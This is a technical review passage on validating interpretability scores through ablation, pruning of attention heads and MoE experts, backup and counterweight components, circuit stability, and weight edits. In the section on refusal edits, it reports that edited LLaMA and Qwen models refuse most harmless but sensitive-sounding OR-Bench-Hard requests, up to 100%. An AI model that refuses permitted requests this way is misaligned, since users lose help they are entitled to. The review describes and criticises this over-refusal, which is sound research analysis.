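In *The Gradient-Causal Gap*, Donald Ye ran the one-at-a-time test on four-layer transformers with four heads and an MLP in each layer, for a total of 20 components. Some models learned to reverse a list of numbers and others to sort one, with ten random seeds per task. The models trained on lists of three to seven numbers and were tested on longer lists, at a length where each model still got some answers right. Each component's importance score was the size of the gradient for one of its weight matrices, and its measured effect was the drop in accuracy after mean ablation.

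The Spearman correlation between score and effect averaged 0.73 for reversal and 0.32 for sorting. In one sorting model it was −0.11, which is weak evidence of an inverted ranking because correlations between unrelated rankings of 20 components have a standard deviation of about 0.23.

In this same model, removing two heads with low gradients and large measured effects cut accuracy from 65% to 33%. Removing two with high gradients and small effects raised it slightly, to 68.5%. Ye had picked the first two heads partly because ablation had already shown that they mattered, so the fall to 33% is weaker evidence against the gradient score than it appears. Ye calls the damage from such removals consistent in the abstract, but reports it for only one of the ten sorting models, the one with the lowest correlation, and for one reversal model.

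The study also tests only gradient size, which is a weak score for the reasons given earlier. Gradient times weight might have done better on the same models. Still, the average correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.32 between two similar tasks, which is a good reason not to assume that a score validated on one behaviour will work on another.

### Routing statistics in three expert models

Methods that prune experts often rely on routing statistics, collected while the model processes ordinary text. Engmann and colleagues tested four such statistics: how often the router picks an expert (utilisation rate), the average size of the expert's output (activation norm), how much that size varies (activation standard deviation), and the average weight the router gives the expert when it is active (mean routing weight).

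They chose 200 positions in Wikipedia text for each test. At each position, they listed the experts that the router had picked, zeroed the one with the highest statistic and recorded the rise in loss on the next token. They then restored it and did the same with the lowest. If the statistic is valid, the first rise should usually be larger. They summarised the differences as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by its standard deviation:

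$$d = \frac{\mathrm{mean}(\Delta L_{\text{high}}-\Delta L_{\text{low}})}{\mathrm{SD}(\Delta L_{\text{high}}-\Delta L_{\text{low}})}$$

If the differences follow a normal distribution, a d of 0.2 means that the higher-ranked expert matters more at about 58% of positions.

The audit covered four statistics at five layers in each of three models (OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite), or 60 combinations. With 20 tests per model, some would pass a 5% threshold by chance, so Engmann and colleagues required a p-value below 0.0025 on a t-test and confirmation by a Wilcoxon test, which is less affected by a few extreme tokens. No combination met both conditions. The largest d, 0.222, was for activation standard deviation in the last layer of the Qwen model. That combination passed the t-test but not the Wilcoxon test (p = 0.036).

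In the conference abstract, Engmann and colleagues give the limit as 0.17 instead of 0.23. The second-largest effect in the full paper is 0.163, so 0.17 would be right if it excluded the Qwen result. They don't explain the difference.

As a control, they ranked experts by the router's weight at the token being tested, which a pruning method can't know in advance. This gave a d of 0.231 (p = 0.0013) at OLMoE's last layer and nothing significant elsewhere. The control shows that 200 positions can reveal an effect of that size, but a true d of 0.1 would pass their t-test threshold only about one time in twenty. The other null results could therefore still be due to too small a sample, though they argue that the control rules this out. The control's Wilcoxon p-value is 0.019, above its corrected threshold of 0.01, so on a strict reading it would fail along with the Qwen result.

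The results for each statistic look somewhat different when averaged over all 15 layers. The averages below aren't in the paper but were calculated from its results.

| Ranking | Positive effects, out of 15 | Largest d | Average d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation rate | 10 | 0.163 | 0.03 |
| Activation norm | 14 | 0.157 | 0.06 |
| Mean routing weight | 8 | 0.129 | 0.01 |
| Activation standard deviation | 12 | 0.222 | 0.06 |
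| Routing weight at the token (control) | 13 | 0.231 | 0.08 |

Of the 60 effects, 44 are positive, although Engmann and colleagues describe the signs as inconsistent, as they would be under pure noise. If the 15 results for each statistic are independent, their average has a standard error of about 0.02. Both activation statistics are then about three standard errors above zero and close to the control. They probably carry a little information about single tokens, but too little to be useful, since a d of 0.06 corresponds to picking the more important expert about 52% of the time.

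### Are the criteria interchangeable?

Engmann and colleagues conclude that pruning by these statistics succeeds because early layers are so redundant that almost any choice of experts works. They base this on a further experiment on OLMoE, in which they zeroed up to seven of the eight active experts at one layer, starting with those the router weighted most. At the tested layers in the first two-thirds of the network, losing seven experts raised the average loss by at most 0.083. At the last layer, the average loss rose by 0.431, mostly because of a minority of tokens. The median rise was below 0.02, but for the worst-affected 5% of tokens it was at least 2.6.

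This is convincing evidence of redundancy within a layer. However, each measurement disturbs only one layer at one position, while pruning disturbs every layer at every position. If the untested layers resembled the tested early ones and the increases in loss added up, removing seven of eight experts in all 16 layers would raise the loss by about 1.2 and more than triple perplexity. The choice of criterion also matters once pruning is heavy enough, as it did in the *FN-Prune* comparison with half of OLMoE's experts removed.

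A null result at single tokens doesn't refute the use of the same statistics over a whole corpus. Suppose the router sends a share $u_i$ of all tokens to expert $i$, and removing the expert raises the loss on those tokens by $\bar\Delta_i$ on average. Removing it everywhere then raises the average loss by roughly

$$D_i \approx u_i\,\bar\Delta_i.$$

The audit compares experts that are active at the same token, so it mainly tests how well a statistic predicts the damage per token from removing an expert, not how often the expert is active. Suppose removing either of two experts does 0.01 of damage on every token that expert processes, but one processes 20% of tokens and the other 2%. Utilisation rate doesn't help identify which matters more at a shared token, but it correctly predicts that removing the first will do ten times as much damage over the corpus.

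Engmann and colleagues accept that their result doesn't directly refute pruning methods, but argue that it undermines the token-level mechanism those methods assume. Pruning by utilisation doesn't need that mechanism. A better objection is that these models were trained with a penalty for unequal expert use, which narrows the differences in $u_i$ that the score depends on. Settling the question would require removing each expert for all tokens and comparing the damage with that expert's statistics, letting the router pick replacements if it will do so in the pruned model.

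Single experts aren't always dispensable, either. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained small models with 1,024 very simple experts in each of eight layers. They guessed each expert's role from the words its output weights make more likely. Blocking one expert associated with time lowered the probability of time words by 33.7% on relevant prompts, and blocking one associated with geography lowered the probability of place names by 23.2%. Blocking the experts chosen for numbers and for connectives such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely used them on the test prompts.

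Blocking a random expert had no effect in any category, but this is a weak control. Only about a dozen of a layer's 1,024 experts process a given token, so a random expert is usually idle. Blocking a random active expert would have been a fairer comparison. The two large effects still show that redundancy depends on the architecture and the behaviour under test, as well as the layer.

### Why single effects do not add up

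Ranking heads by single removals also fails for the backup pair described earlier. Suppose the pair is two heads and a third head does nothing.

| Removed | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| First head | 0 |
| Second head | 0 |
| Third head | 0 |
| First and second | 5 |
| First and third | 0 |

The one-at-a-time test ties all three heads for the lowest rank. An engineer who uses this ranking to prune two heads has a one in three chance of removing the pair that the model can't do without.

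Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. A backup that is completely dormant in the intact model can have the same activation, gradient and single-removal effect as an irrelevant component, so no score built from those quantities can distinguish the two until another component is removed.

The usual way to write the missing part is as an interaction. For two components it is

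$$I_{12} = \Delta_{12}-\Delta_1-\Delta_2,$$

where $\Delta_{12}$ is the damage from removing both. It is 5 for the first two heads. The damage from a whole mask $M$ is the sum of the single effects, the pairwise interactions, and further terms for triples and larger groups:

$$\Delta_M = \sum_{i\in M}\Delta_i + \sum_{i<j} I_{ij} + \dots$$

A mask that removes 30% of LLaMA-3.1-8B's heads covers 307 heads, which form 46,971 pairs. Estimating a separate effect for every pair and larger group is impractical, but removing all 307 heads together measures their total effect in one run.

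Interactions can also have the opposite sign, when two components work only as a pair and losing either does all the damage. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, measured both kinds in a version of Llama-3.2-1B that replaces the MLPs with a large set of learned features. They restored features to a damaged model and asked whether two together recovered more than the sum of their separate contributions. A feature for words beginning with J and one for given names recovered 0.156 more. The J feature and another for "Jacob" recovered 0.375 less, presumably because they supply much the same evidence. (Since this test restores features instead of removing them, redundancy gives a negative number.)

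When Chen and colleagues altered features one at a time, most had no measurable effect. On average, only about 185 features had a measurable effect in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B. Ranking by single effects therefore made the choice almost random after roughly the first 200 features, whereas a gradient-based estimate could still order the rest. Direct measurement was thus a worse way to select features than an approximation. Adding a term for positive interactions improved selection further when the researchers could keep only 50 features, but made no difference at 200.

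### Backups and counterweights

Researchers use the term self-repair for the tendency of later components to make up for the loss of an earlier one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) includes a minimal model of it. The output is $y=x+f$, where $x$ is a component that copies the input $u$. The second component returns

$$f = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if } x=u\\ u & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the intact model, $x$ supplies the entire output. Setting it to zero changes nothing, because $f$ then supplies the same output. The same paper points out that removing $x$ also changes nothing if $f=-x$, because $f$ always cancels $x$. A zero effect alone therefore can't distinguish a vital component with a backup from one whose output is always cancelled.

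Gong and colleagues study the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, measuring how strongly the model prefers the correct name to the repeated one. This margin is 2.57 in the intact model. Removing the three main Name Mover heads lowers it by only 0.28, because eight documented backup heads compensate. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each group alone.

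To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues remove the main heads, measure how much each remaining head matters, and subtract how much it mattered before the removal. This ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ablating heads one at a time and 50% for guessing. The figure dropped to 40% when they instead removed three other heads that did similar damage at similar depths, so the method depends on removing the right heads, which the user must specify. This is less of a restriction in pruning, because the engineer already has a mask and can test which of the remaining heads have become critical.

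The amount of repair also depends on how much has been removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removes ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text in Pythia-410M, one at a time. As more are removed, the backup heads respond more strongly, and other heads that normally suppress the token the model is about to copy gradually stop doing so. By the tenth removal, this suppression is almost completely gone, so reducing it can't compensate for further losses. A test that removes one head measures the network while it still has most of this capacity to compensate.

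Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea of a backup that switches on. They studied how four models judge whether a statement is true, a task in which one or two neurons carry about half of the effect. Instead of deleting these core neurons, they varied the strength $\lambda$ of the true-or-false signal in them, from 1 (intact) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). A later neuron's support for the right answer followed a straight line:

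$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda.$$

$\gamma$ was reliably negative for 52 of the 81 later neurons and directions they tested. Many of these 52 work against the right answer in the intact model, and do so less as the core weakens. To someone who compares only the intact and damaged models, this reduced opposition looks like compensation for the damage.

Lines fitted to the responses at three strengths predicted the responses at two intermediate strengths fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model. This favours a gradual response over an abrupt switch within that range, though another smooth curve might fit about as well. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights favour words for truth or falsity, so the 52 don't show how common counterweights are in general. On the GPT-2 name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could reach followed the line, all as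 counterweights, so some heads may still be real backups.

Counterweights may be a bigger problem for pruning than dormant backups. Removing a counterweight by itself improves the model's answers, so pruning by signed damage deletes it first. But if the same mask also weakens the core neurons, keeping the counterweight would have been less harmful, or even helpful.

### Removing as much as the application removes

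Even a very high one-at-a-time correlation therefore can't replace the deletion test. If the engineer plans to prune 307 heads, she has to remove all 307 together and compare the damage with that from matched random masks of 307. She has to remove experts at every token in all the layers she plans to prune.

She can still use the single effects to predict the joint damage by adding them up over the mask. If the measured joint damage is much larger than the sum, the mask probably contains components that compensate for each other, and she can remove the heads in smaller batches, measuring the rest again after each batch. If she wants a correlation at the scale where she will use the score, she can build several masks of the planned size with different total scores and check whether the totals predict the damage.

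Testing in batches only partly solves the problem, because the result also depends on the order of removal and the pool of candidates. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) searched five models for the heads that copy a domain name or IP address from the prompt. One procedure tested heads one at a time and kept up to 20. Another built a set of up to ten, at each step adding the head whose removal did the most further damage. The two sets had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.12 to 0.20. If a set of 20 contained all ten heads from the smaller set, the overlap would be 0.5. Kadir and colleagues report that both sets were equally damaging.

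The second procedure can identify a head that matters only after others are removed, but it was limited to the 30 heads with the largest individual effects. That excludes any backup head that has no effect while the others are intact. Each model was run only once, so it is also unclear how much of the disagreement is noise.

### Valid effects that change from input to input

Two selectors can thus select different heads and both correctly predict the damage. One selector can also select different heads on two samples. Suppose a network has 100 pairs of interchangeable heads, and a mask safely removes one head from each pair. If sampling noise decides which one, two such masks share about 50 heads and have a Jaccard overlap of 0.33. Both masks are harmless, so low stability would be a poor reason to reject either.

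Causal effects can also vary because the network works differently on different inputs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured the exact effects of edges in GPT-2 small, which are connections that carry one component's output to a later one. They replaced what an edge carries on one prompt with what it carries on an altered prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was about half the mean. For a common gradient-based estimate of the effect, it often exceeded the mean.

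Each exact effect is valid for its own prompt and intervention, but it would poorly predict the effect on the next prompt. The average is much steadier. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average has an error of about 5% over 100 independent prompts and about 1.6% over 1,000. With the gradient-based estimate, the error over 100 prompts would be 10% or more. Natural variation between prompts therefore explains only part of why circuits change so much, and the approximation and the cut-off must also contribute.

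The circuits change a lot when the prompts are resampled. Méloux and colleagues sampled their prompts with replacement to make 100 new data sets, then used gradient-based methods to find a circuit for each. The overlap between two circuits averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks, below the 0.8 they tentatively suggest as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

Low overlap between circuits was sometimes harmless, as with the paired heads. On a year-completion task in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, six of seven analysis settings gave circuits that disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts. One of the six was the reference circuit, and the other five had overlaps with it of between 0.09 and 0.57, partly because their sizes differed. On the names task, however, the circuits disagreed with the model on 69% to 82% of prompts. The search failed to find a good circuit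 for that task, so redundancy does not explain the instability.

### What recurrence cannot certify

One way to handle unstable circuits is to keep only the parts that appear repeatedly. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) starts from a graph that estimates how strongly the features active on one prompt influence each other and the answer. Analysts normally delete the weak parts of such a graph, and the result depends on the thresholds they choose. Parekh applies several combinations of thresholds and keeps only the edges that remain under all of them. This consensus is about a fortieth of the size of the set of edges that remain under at least one combination.

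To test whether the consensus features causally affect the output, Parekh copied their activations from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the output moved towards that answer. Over 20 prompts, the average shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for an equal number of random features and 1.6 for features matched on estimated influence. Copying every surviving feature gave a shift of 34.2. The consensus features clearly had more effect than either control, though oddly the matched features had less effect than the random ones.

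It is less clear that recurrence explains the result. The comparison appears among analyses that used three combinations of thresholds, and the three that the paper describes are nested, so each stricter one keeps a subset of what the looser ones keep. In that case, as Parekh explains, the consensus is simply the strictest single circuit. In the same analyses, an edge's recurrence had a Spearman correlation of only 0.29 with its measured effect. Three settings allow only three levels of recurrence, which limits the correlation, but it is still low for a measure meant to identify reliable structure.

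All the settings reuse one set of influence estimates from one prompt, so an edge with a large estimate survives most thresholds whether or not the estimate is right. The backwards activation ranking described earlier similarly repeats on every sample. Recurrence across thresholds rules out an unlucky threshold, but it doesn't show that the edge matters on other prompts, which is the variation Méloux and colleagues measured, or that the model would fail without it.

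Requiring heads to recur as important across new samples of text would deal with the first problem, but redundancy can make this test fail in two ways. In the network with 100 interchangeable pairs, suppose that one head of each pair, chosen at random for each sample, is marked as important. The chance that a given head is marked in all nine samples is 1 in 512, so someone who keeps only the recurrent heads will usually lose both members of a pair. If the engineer instead measures the exact effect of removing each head alone, both members of a pair have zero effect on every sample. Both are then listed as safe to prune every time, and the mistake shows up only when they are removed together.

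## Testing a score that guides a behavioural edit

A score can pass every deletion test for pruning and still be useless for editing. Pruning is meant to remove parts of a model without changing what it does, whereas a removal made as an edit is meant to change one behaviour and leave everything else alone.

Suppose someone wants to make a chatbot refuse more harmful requests by zeroing a few neuron rows. The table shows the effect of zeroing each of four rows in an invented model.

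| Row | Rise in average loss on ordinary text | Change in refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | None |
| B | 0.001 | +5 points |
| C | 0.001 | −5 points |
| D | 0.001 | None |

A score for general importance ranks A first and doesn't distinguish between the other three. A score for the size of a row's effect on refusal identifies B and C, but without the sign the editor can't tell which of them to zero. She needs a score that measures the size and direction of each row's effect on refusal and gives a low rank to generally important rows like A.

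### From prompts to a mask

Eswar and colleagues build such a score from CAST, a collection that pairs harmful requests with similar harmless ones in five domains (hate, crime, adult, medical and legal). They choose the rows in five steps.

1. Measure how strongly the model leans towards refusing each prompt. The margin $m(x)$ is the average logit of tokens that begin a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", minus the average logit of tokens that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure".
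2. Use LRP or integrated gradients (IG) to divide the margin among the rows. Row $i$ receives relevance $R_i(x)$, which is negative if the row pushes towards compliance.
3. Average each row's push towards compliance, $\max(-R_i(x),0)$, over the harmful prompts and convert it to a percentile rank within its layer. Do the same for the harmless prompts.
4. Subtract the harmless rank from the harmful one to get the contrast $C_i$. Rows that help with any request should have similar ranks on both sets and cancel out.
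5. Subtract a penalty for rows that matter to ordinary text, and zero the share $k$ of rows with the highest result.

The final score is

$$S_i = C_i - \lambda\, r_i^{\text{text}},$$

where $r_i^{\text{text}}$ is the row's percentile rank for predicting Wikipedia text and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Three invented rows show how it works with $\lambda=0.5$.

| Row | Rank on harmful prompts | Rank on harmless prompts | Contrast | Rank on ordinary text | Final score |
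|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.90 | −0.44 |
| F | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.225 |
| G | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

E pushes hardest towards compliance, but it does so on every kind of request. F has the largest contrast, but the model's handling of ordinary text also depends on it. The method therefore zeroes G first.

In the hate edit on LLaMA-3.1-8B, with 2% of the rows zeroed, raising the penalty $\lambda$ from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered perplexity from 21 to 13 and raised refusal from 70.4% to 81.4%. The paper also reports that perplexity collapses without any penalty, but its table of settings starts at 0.3 and does not include that case.

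The paper's main text defines the margin using the highest logit in each group of tokens, while its algorithm uses the average, as above. This difference matters to anyone who reimplements the score because it can change whether the model appears to lean towards refusal. If three refusal tokens have logits of 10, 1 and 1 and three compliance tokens have 9, 6 and 6, the margin is 1 using the highest logits and −3 using the averages.

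Step 3 also leaves out the prompts on which a row pushes towards refusal. A row that pushes towards compliance on half the harmful prompts and equally hard towards refusal on the other half gets a positive compliance score, even though its average effect is zero.

### Refusal on LLaMA-3.1-8B

Eswar and colleagues tested five selectors on the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B, using a separate classifier to label each reply as a refusal or not. The table gives results for hate and crime, with refusal rates on CAST's harmful test prompts. The unedited model refuses 48.8% of the hate prompts and solves 51.0% of the GSM8K mathematics problems. It also refuses 30% of the requests in OR-Bench-Hard, which are harmless but sound harmful.

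| Selector | Edit | Harmful prompts refused | OR-Bench-Hard refused | GSM8K solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | Hate | 82.4% | 78% | 29.2% |
| | Crime | 90.8% | 88% | 18.8% |
| IG | Hate | 84.4% | 81% | 23.6% |
| | Crime | 83.8% | 66% | 17.1% |
| Consensus-2 | Hate | 84.6% | 83% | 25.5% |
| | Crime | 94.8% | 87% | 20.1% |
| Mean activation | Hate | 12.4% | 19% | 13.5% |
| | Crime | 8.0% | 16% | 30.3% |
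| Random rows | Hate | 38.4% | 46% | 7.7% |
| | Crime | 29.8% | 46% | 1.0% |

The three attribution selectors raise refusal to between 82% and 95%, while mean activation fails, lowering refusal of hate prompts from 48.8% to 12.4%. The comparison is uneven because mean activation uses the unsigned size of a row's output, so it can't distinguish rows that push towards compliance from rows that push towards refusal. A signed version, such as activation multiplied by the gradient of the margin, would test activations more fairly.

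Some of the drop may also come from zeroing rows in general, since zeroing random rows lowers hate refusal too. A layer-matched control for the mean-activation mask would show how much of the drop this explains, but the paper doesn't include one.

The experiment did not include row-summed Wanda, the most stable selector, so the evidence that a stable selector can fail at this task comes only from mean activation on one model. Still, there is reason to expect Wanda to do badly, because the contrast depends on ranks that differ between harmful and harmless prompts, and Wanda's ranks barely change even between Wikipedia and web text. Subtracting one ranking from the other would leave little difference to select on.

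### Settings chosen on the test prompts

The editor also has to choose $\lambda$ and the share of rows to zero. Eswar and colleagues reported whichever of 36 combinations refused the most harmful prompts within their limits. Their appendix defines the reported rates on the test prompts, and they describe no separate validation set, so they used the same prompts to choose the settings and to report the result. This probably inflates the rates by less than four percentage points.

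The paper also claims that signal density, measured on calibration data alone, can predict how many rows an edit needs. Signal density is the share of rows whose contrast exceeds 0.5 in either direction. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, LRP's density is 5.8% for hate, 2.8% for adult and 2.4% for medical, but the chosen masks set 2%, 1% and 10% of the rows to zero. The medical edit removes ten times as many rows as the adult edit at almost the same density, so the predictor isn't reliable enough to replace a search.

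The same results undermine the paper's conclusion that the damage in the medical and legal edits comes from the number of rows and not from the selector. After LRP's medical edit, which zeroes 10% of the rows, the model refuses 74.2% of the harmful prompts and solves no GSM8K problems. After IG's medical edit, which zeroes 1%, it refuses 57.6% of the prompts and still solves 17.9% of the problems. The selector therefore affects how many rows the edit zeroes. The selection rule matters too, because it always favours more refusal, even when the model loses abilities that perplexity doesn't measure.

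### The layer-matched control

To check whether the particular rows matter, Eswar and colleagues compared LRP's mask for each domain with three layer-matched random masks.

| Domain | Rows zeroed | Refusal, LRP's rows | Refusal, random rows (average) | Refusal, random rows (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% | 38.6% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% | 36.0% |
| Adult | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% | 8.0% |
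| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% | 1.4% |

LRP's rows do far better in every domain, so the number of rows taken from each layer can't explain the result. In the pruning test at 30% removal, by contrast, LRP's lowest-ranked rows were no safer to remove than random rows from the same layers. Whether LRP picks useful rows within a layer can therefore depend on what the scores are used for.

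On hate prompts, the refusal rate of these controls falls well below the baseline, although the paper describes it as near-baseline. The unedited model refuses 48.8% of hate prompts, so LRP's edit gains about 33 points over that model and 54 over the control. On legal prompts, the unedited model refuses only 2.4%, so the two gains are nearly equal.

A control can fall below the baseline because random deletion damages the model, and a damaged model may fail to refuse because it can't write a coherent refusal. In the separate test of plain random masks, zeroing 2% of the rows cut MMLU accuracy from 68.0% to 25.4%, about the level of guessing, and left the model unable to solve any GSM8K problems. The hate control zeroes the same share of rows, and the medical control zeroes five times as many.

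LRP's masks have an advantage because the penalty steers them away from rows that ordinary text needs, while the random masks include such rows. The comparison therefore combines the benefits of finding rows related to refusal and avoiding damage to the model. To separate them, the editor could draw random rows from the same layers that are about as important for ordinary text as LRP's rows. If refusal then stayed near 48.8%, the best estimate of what LRP's contrast adds on hate would be about 33 points.

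General damage can't explain why LRP's masks raise refusal above the unedited model's rate, so the evidence for LRP's choice of rows is still strong. But this evidence covers only LRP on one model. Eswar and colleagues ran no layer-matched controls for the IG or Consensus-2 edits, or for any edit on the other three models they tested.

Small differences between the selectors mean little. When the control experiment scored the real masks again, the model with LRP's legal edit refused 56.0% of the prompts, compared with 48.0% in the main results, even though it generates text without random sampling. On hate, the three attribution selectors are only 2.2 points apart.

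The order of the methods also changes between models. On the two smaller LLaMA models, edits guided by IG produced more refusals than edits guided by LRP in nine of ten comparisons. On LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, each method produced more refusals in five of the ten, so an editor has to compare them on the model being edited.

### What the edit costs

The edited model still answers most plainly harmless requests but, as noted earlier, it refuses between 57% and 88% of OR-Bench-Hard, up from 30%.

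After LRP's crime edit, the model refuses 86% of the requests in SorryBench, a benchmark of harmful requests in 45 categories, and 88% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard. Averaged over the six attribution edits for hate and crime, the rates are 86% and about 80%. On requests from outside CAST, the edited model seems to refuse mostly based on how sensitive a request sounds. The effect is stronger on Qwen3-8B, where LRP's edits for crime and adult content raise the refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard from 60% to 100%.

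The hate and crime edits also lower GSM8K accuracy from 51% by 22 to 34 percentage points, yet perplexity rises by only 2 to 4 points. Perplexity is an especially weak check here because the penalty protects rows that predict Wikipedia text, and the perplexity test also uses Wikipedia text.

The cause of the loss in mathematics isn't clear. Deleting rows is harmful in itself, since zeroing as little as 0.5% of them at random removes almost all GSM8K accuracy. The edited models may also refuse some of the problems, and running the refusal classifier on their GSM8K answers would show how often.

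### The same cues in the score and the judge

A model that apologises and then answers a harmful request could satisfy both the score and the classifier. The score uses only the first token of the reply, which can be ambiguous because "I must decline" and many helpful answers both begin with "I".

The SorryBench results that Eswar and colleagues offer as evidence against such mimicry are only partly convincing. LLaMA-3.1-8B refuses 76% to 98% of the SorryBench requests after the attribution edits for hate and crime, but it also refuses 78% and 84% with random masks. Without a layer-matched control on this benchmark, it's hard to credit the chosen rows for the result. The evidence for hate is clearer on LLaMA-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, where attribution edits raise the SorryBench score and random masks lower it.

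Each edit also seems to have been tested only on the SorryBench requests from its own domain. The unedited LLaMA-3.2-1B scores about 54% in the hate comparison and 20% in the medical one, and these scores would have to match if both comparisons used the whole benchmark. So the results probably show how an edit performs on new prompts about the same kind of harm, not on all 45 categories.

Deleting the first sentence of every reply before classifying it would take less work than using a judge that assesses the whole reply. If the measured refusal rate then fell sharply, much of the apparent success would come from the opening words.

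### Two masks that both work

LRP and IG install refusal with mostly different rows. In every model and domain, the Jaccard overlap between their highest-ranked 1% of rows is 3% to 6%. For hate on LLaMA-3.1-8B it is 5.9%, so the two sets of 13,763 rows share about 1,500. Two random sets of that size would share about 140.

LRP and IG both produce working edits, which supports the claim that each mask is sufficient. IG's edit works even though it leaves most of LRP's top rows in place, which counts against either mask being the unique mechanism of refusal. The mask depends more on the method than on the kind of harm. On Qwen3-8B, LRP's top rows for hate and crime overlap by 44.5%, while LRP's and IG's top rows for hate overlap by 4.9%.

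Two masks that restore refusal can have low overlap even if the network has no backup copies of a refusal mechanism. Suppose 100 rows contribute −0.1 each to the refusal margin on a harmful request, and the rest of the model contributes 6. The margin is −4, so the model complies. Zeroing any 45 of those rows raises it to 0.5, and the model refuses. Two masks of 45 rows can therefore both work without sharing any rows, even though zeroing one row doesn't change what the others contribute.

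In this example, the removed rows support compliance, and the refusal comes from parts of the model that the edit didn't change. The real edits also remove rows with a high compliance score, so they show where a change can produce refusal, but they don't locate the computation that recognises a harmful request. Eswar and colleagues make a stronger claim when they say that refusal "lives in a redundant subspace".

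The overlap figures also don't show whether zeroing the shared rows causes most of the edit's effect. The editor could test this by zeroing only the 1,500 shared rows, then only the rows unique to each method. She should use the actual masks, because the reported overlap compares sets of 1% of the rows, while the working hate masks zero 2% for LRP and 0.5% for IG.

The paper's description of refusal as concentrated in the MLP also needs a baseline. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, gate and up rows make up 77.6% of LRP's top 1%, compared with 66.7% of all the rows the method can choose, so the concentration is modest.

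### Where a fact shows up and where an edit works

A score measured by one intervention won't necessarily guide a different one. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with facts stored in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers.

They located each fact by causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle" lowers it to 0.001. The researchers then copy the MLP outputs from a few neighbouring layers of the undisturbed run into the noisy one and measure how much of the lost probability returns:

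$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}.$$

If restoring some layers brings the probability back to 0.46, their tracing effect is about 0.5. This is direct causal evidence that those layers carry information about the answer.

The editing method, ROME, changes the down projection in one MLP layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. The rewrite score measures how much the probability of the new answer rises, as a share of the largest possible rise. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work better in layers with a large tracing effect for that fact.

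Across 652 facts, a larger tracing effect did not predict a more successful ROME edit. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

This result is partly a ceiling effect. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most layers had little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tested three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

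The relation was strongest when the edit most resembled the tracing experiment. In this version, called Fact Forcing, the researchers fine-tuned the model to give the true answer despite the noise. The tracing effect then explained about 3% more of the variation. That gain is statistically reliable but too small to guide an edit, and always editing an early or middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

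Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that editing one layer can override information from others. Their experiments don't establish this explanation, but they show why the two measurements can differ. Tracing restores activations in a damaged run to recover a true answer, whereas ROME rewrites weights in an intact model to produce a false one. Tracing results can therefore correctly show where information passes through the model without predicting where an edit will work.

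Causal tracing did help in a more limited way. It drew attention to MLP layers at the subject's last token, and ROME works better on average when it targets that token. Tracing results averaged over facts can therefore suggest a reasonable default location for an edit, even when the result for a single fact can't improve on that default.

Anyone testing a score should use the intervention that the application will use. If an editor plans to zero 2% of the rows, she has to zero those rows together and measure refusal. If she fine-tunes them instead, she needs a new test, because the best rows to zero may not be the best to fine-tune. She also needs a new test if she changes the target behaviour or the kind of prompt.

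### Feature interventions after pruning

An intervention may also stop working when the model changes. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) studied this in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* using sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that re-express a model's activations as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers switch off features to test what they do. Gupte and colleagues removed half of each model's weights and repeated these tests with autoencoders trained on the original models.

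The table gives averages for the middle layers of Google's Gemma-2-2B. The reconstruction score measures how well the model's predictions are preserved when the autoencoder's output replaces the real activations. The bias-removal score measures whether switching off features removes unwanted links, such as the one between gender and profession. The selectivity score measures whether switching off one concept's features affects that concept and spares the rest. Higher is better in every column.

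| Pruning method | Reconstruction | Bias removal | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.989 | 0.305 | 0.042 |
| Magnitude | 0.964 | 0.130 | 0.009 |
| Wanda | 0.989 | 0.240 | 0.030 |
| SparseGPT | 0.987 | 0.210 | 0.026 |

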